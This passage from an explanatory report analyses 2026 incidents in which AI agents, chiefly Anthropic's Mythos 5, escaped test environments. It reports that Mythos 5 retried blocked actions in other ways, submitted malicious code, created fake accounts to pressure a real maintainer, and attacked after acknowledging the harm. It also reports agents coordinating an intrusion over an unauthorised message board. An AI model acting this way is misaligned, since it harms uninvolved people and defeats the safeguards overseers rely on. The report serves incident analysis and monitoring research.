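The test with fresh copies suggests another approach, in which a separate model that hasn't read the agent's interpretation judges whether each tool output came from a real system and passes its answer to the monitor. The monitor would then have both the agent's explanation and an assessment that the explanation hadn't influenced. The approach would also produce false alarms in exercises that are realistic but properly isolated.

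Anthropic tested a filter from Claude Code that checks actions before they run. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. The last figure may be low because the filter is instructed to allow ordinary hacking exercises. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action in another way, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking.

Anthropic has since built monitors that halt a run when a model tries to leave its test environment, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Anthropic designed the monitors after learning about the incidents, so it is less clear how well they would catch a new kind of intrusion.

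None of these systems monitored the original runs. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the lack of monitoring the "common failure" in several incidents that summer. The incidents otherwise had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and UK AISI deliberately gave its models access.

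### Was Mythos 5 unusual?

Anthropic built simulated exercises with similar features to see whether the incidents reflected a wider tendency. In one, the only solution was outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that the environment or the people in it were fake, and it was right. This makes the rates hard to apply to real systems. The language model that ran the exercises was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates.

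Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across these replications. But in Anthropic's own results for coding tasks that a model could complete only by crossing a boundary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%.

On a separate test of biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, while several older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. This was a more important surprise, because the model behind the most serious incident scored as less biased than some models that had caused no known incident. Greater ability or persistence might explain the difference, or the test might not measure the kind of bias that mattered in the real run.

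Anthropic didn't find a single cause in the model's training, but found that training on more tasks that reward respecting limits reduced the bias score. A version of Mythos 5 trained on a broader set of these tasks averaged about 2.8 across 12 scenarios run five times each, compared with 4.1 for the final model.

Anthropic had tried early versions of such tasks but left them out of the final model's training. It worried that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. The comparison is good evidence that different training could have made the model less biased. It doesn't establish that the broader training would have prevented the intrusion, because Anthropic compared scores in simulated scenarios and didn't replay the incident with the other version.

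### Checks by outsiders

Anthropic was investigating its own product. Its staff chose where to restart the runs, designed the graders and decided which transcripts to publish. They replaced a comfortable explanation with one more damaging to the company, which counts in their favour, but outsiders still need to check the result.

The best outside evidence comes from a different incident. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

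The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* tested the model by editing the summary left by a compaction, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it continued the task instead of being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the summary also had a section of instructions not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

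These results support Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 could acknowledge harm and carry on, but seem to conflict with its finding that one plain statement stopped the planned upload. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output just before the model's next action, while UK AISI put its edits in a summary of earlier work. The scope reminders also lost much of their effect when they came earlier. But the two tests used different tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

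The UK study also has stronger evidence that the reasoning was biased and not just careless. It lists 15 clearly invalid arguments that models used about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that he was an AI agent because his project included a file of instructions for Claude, although a person who codes with Claude would have the same file. All the invalid arguments favoured the view that he was simulated, whereas carelessness alone should have produced some errors in the other direction.

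The problem extends beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in one experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The study was not fully independent, since UK AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings. Its tool replies were also simulated.

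METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The first phase was due to last eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR appears not to have published any findings on the incidents. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

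METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack over several days. Each run in Anthropic's incidents instead involved a single model working alone, so the OpenAI findings can't confirm or refute Anthropic's explanation.

Anthropic has also released the Mythos 5 transcript. Outsiders have used public traces to fill in some details. Hakan (2026) describes in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, how a member of an online group that tracks AI agents correctly identified the package the model had uploaded. This helps confirm what the model did, but not why it did it.

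With the transcript, anyone can check Anthropic's reading of the model's reasoning or ask other models to classify the tool outputs. The reruns would be much harder for outsiders to repeat, because the safeguards on Anthropic's released models would block the exercise within its first 7,000 tokens, so a researcher would need special access. With that access, METR could repeat the test on fresh copies of Mythos 5, this time including the original prompt's false statement about the internet. If the copies still judged most of the outputs to be real, the prompt could not explain why the model had dismissed them during the run.
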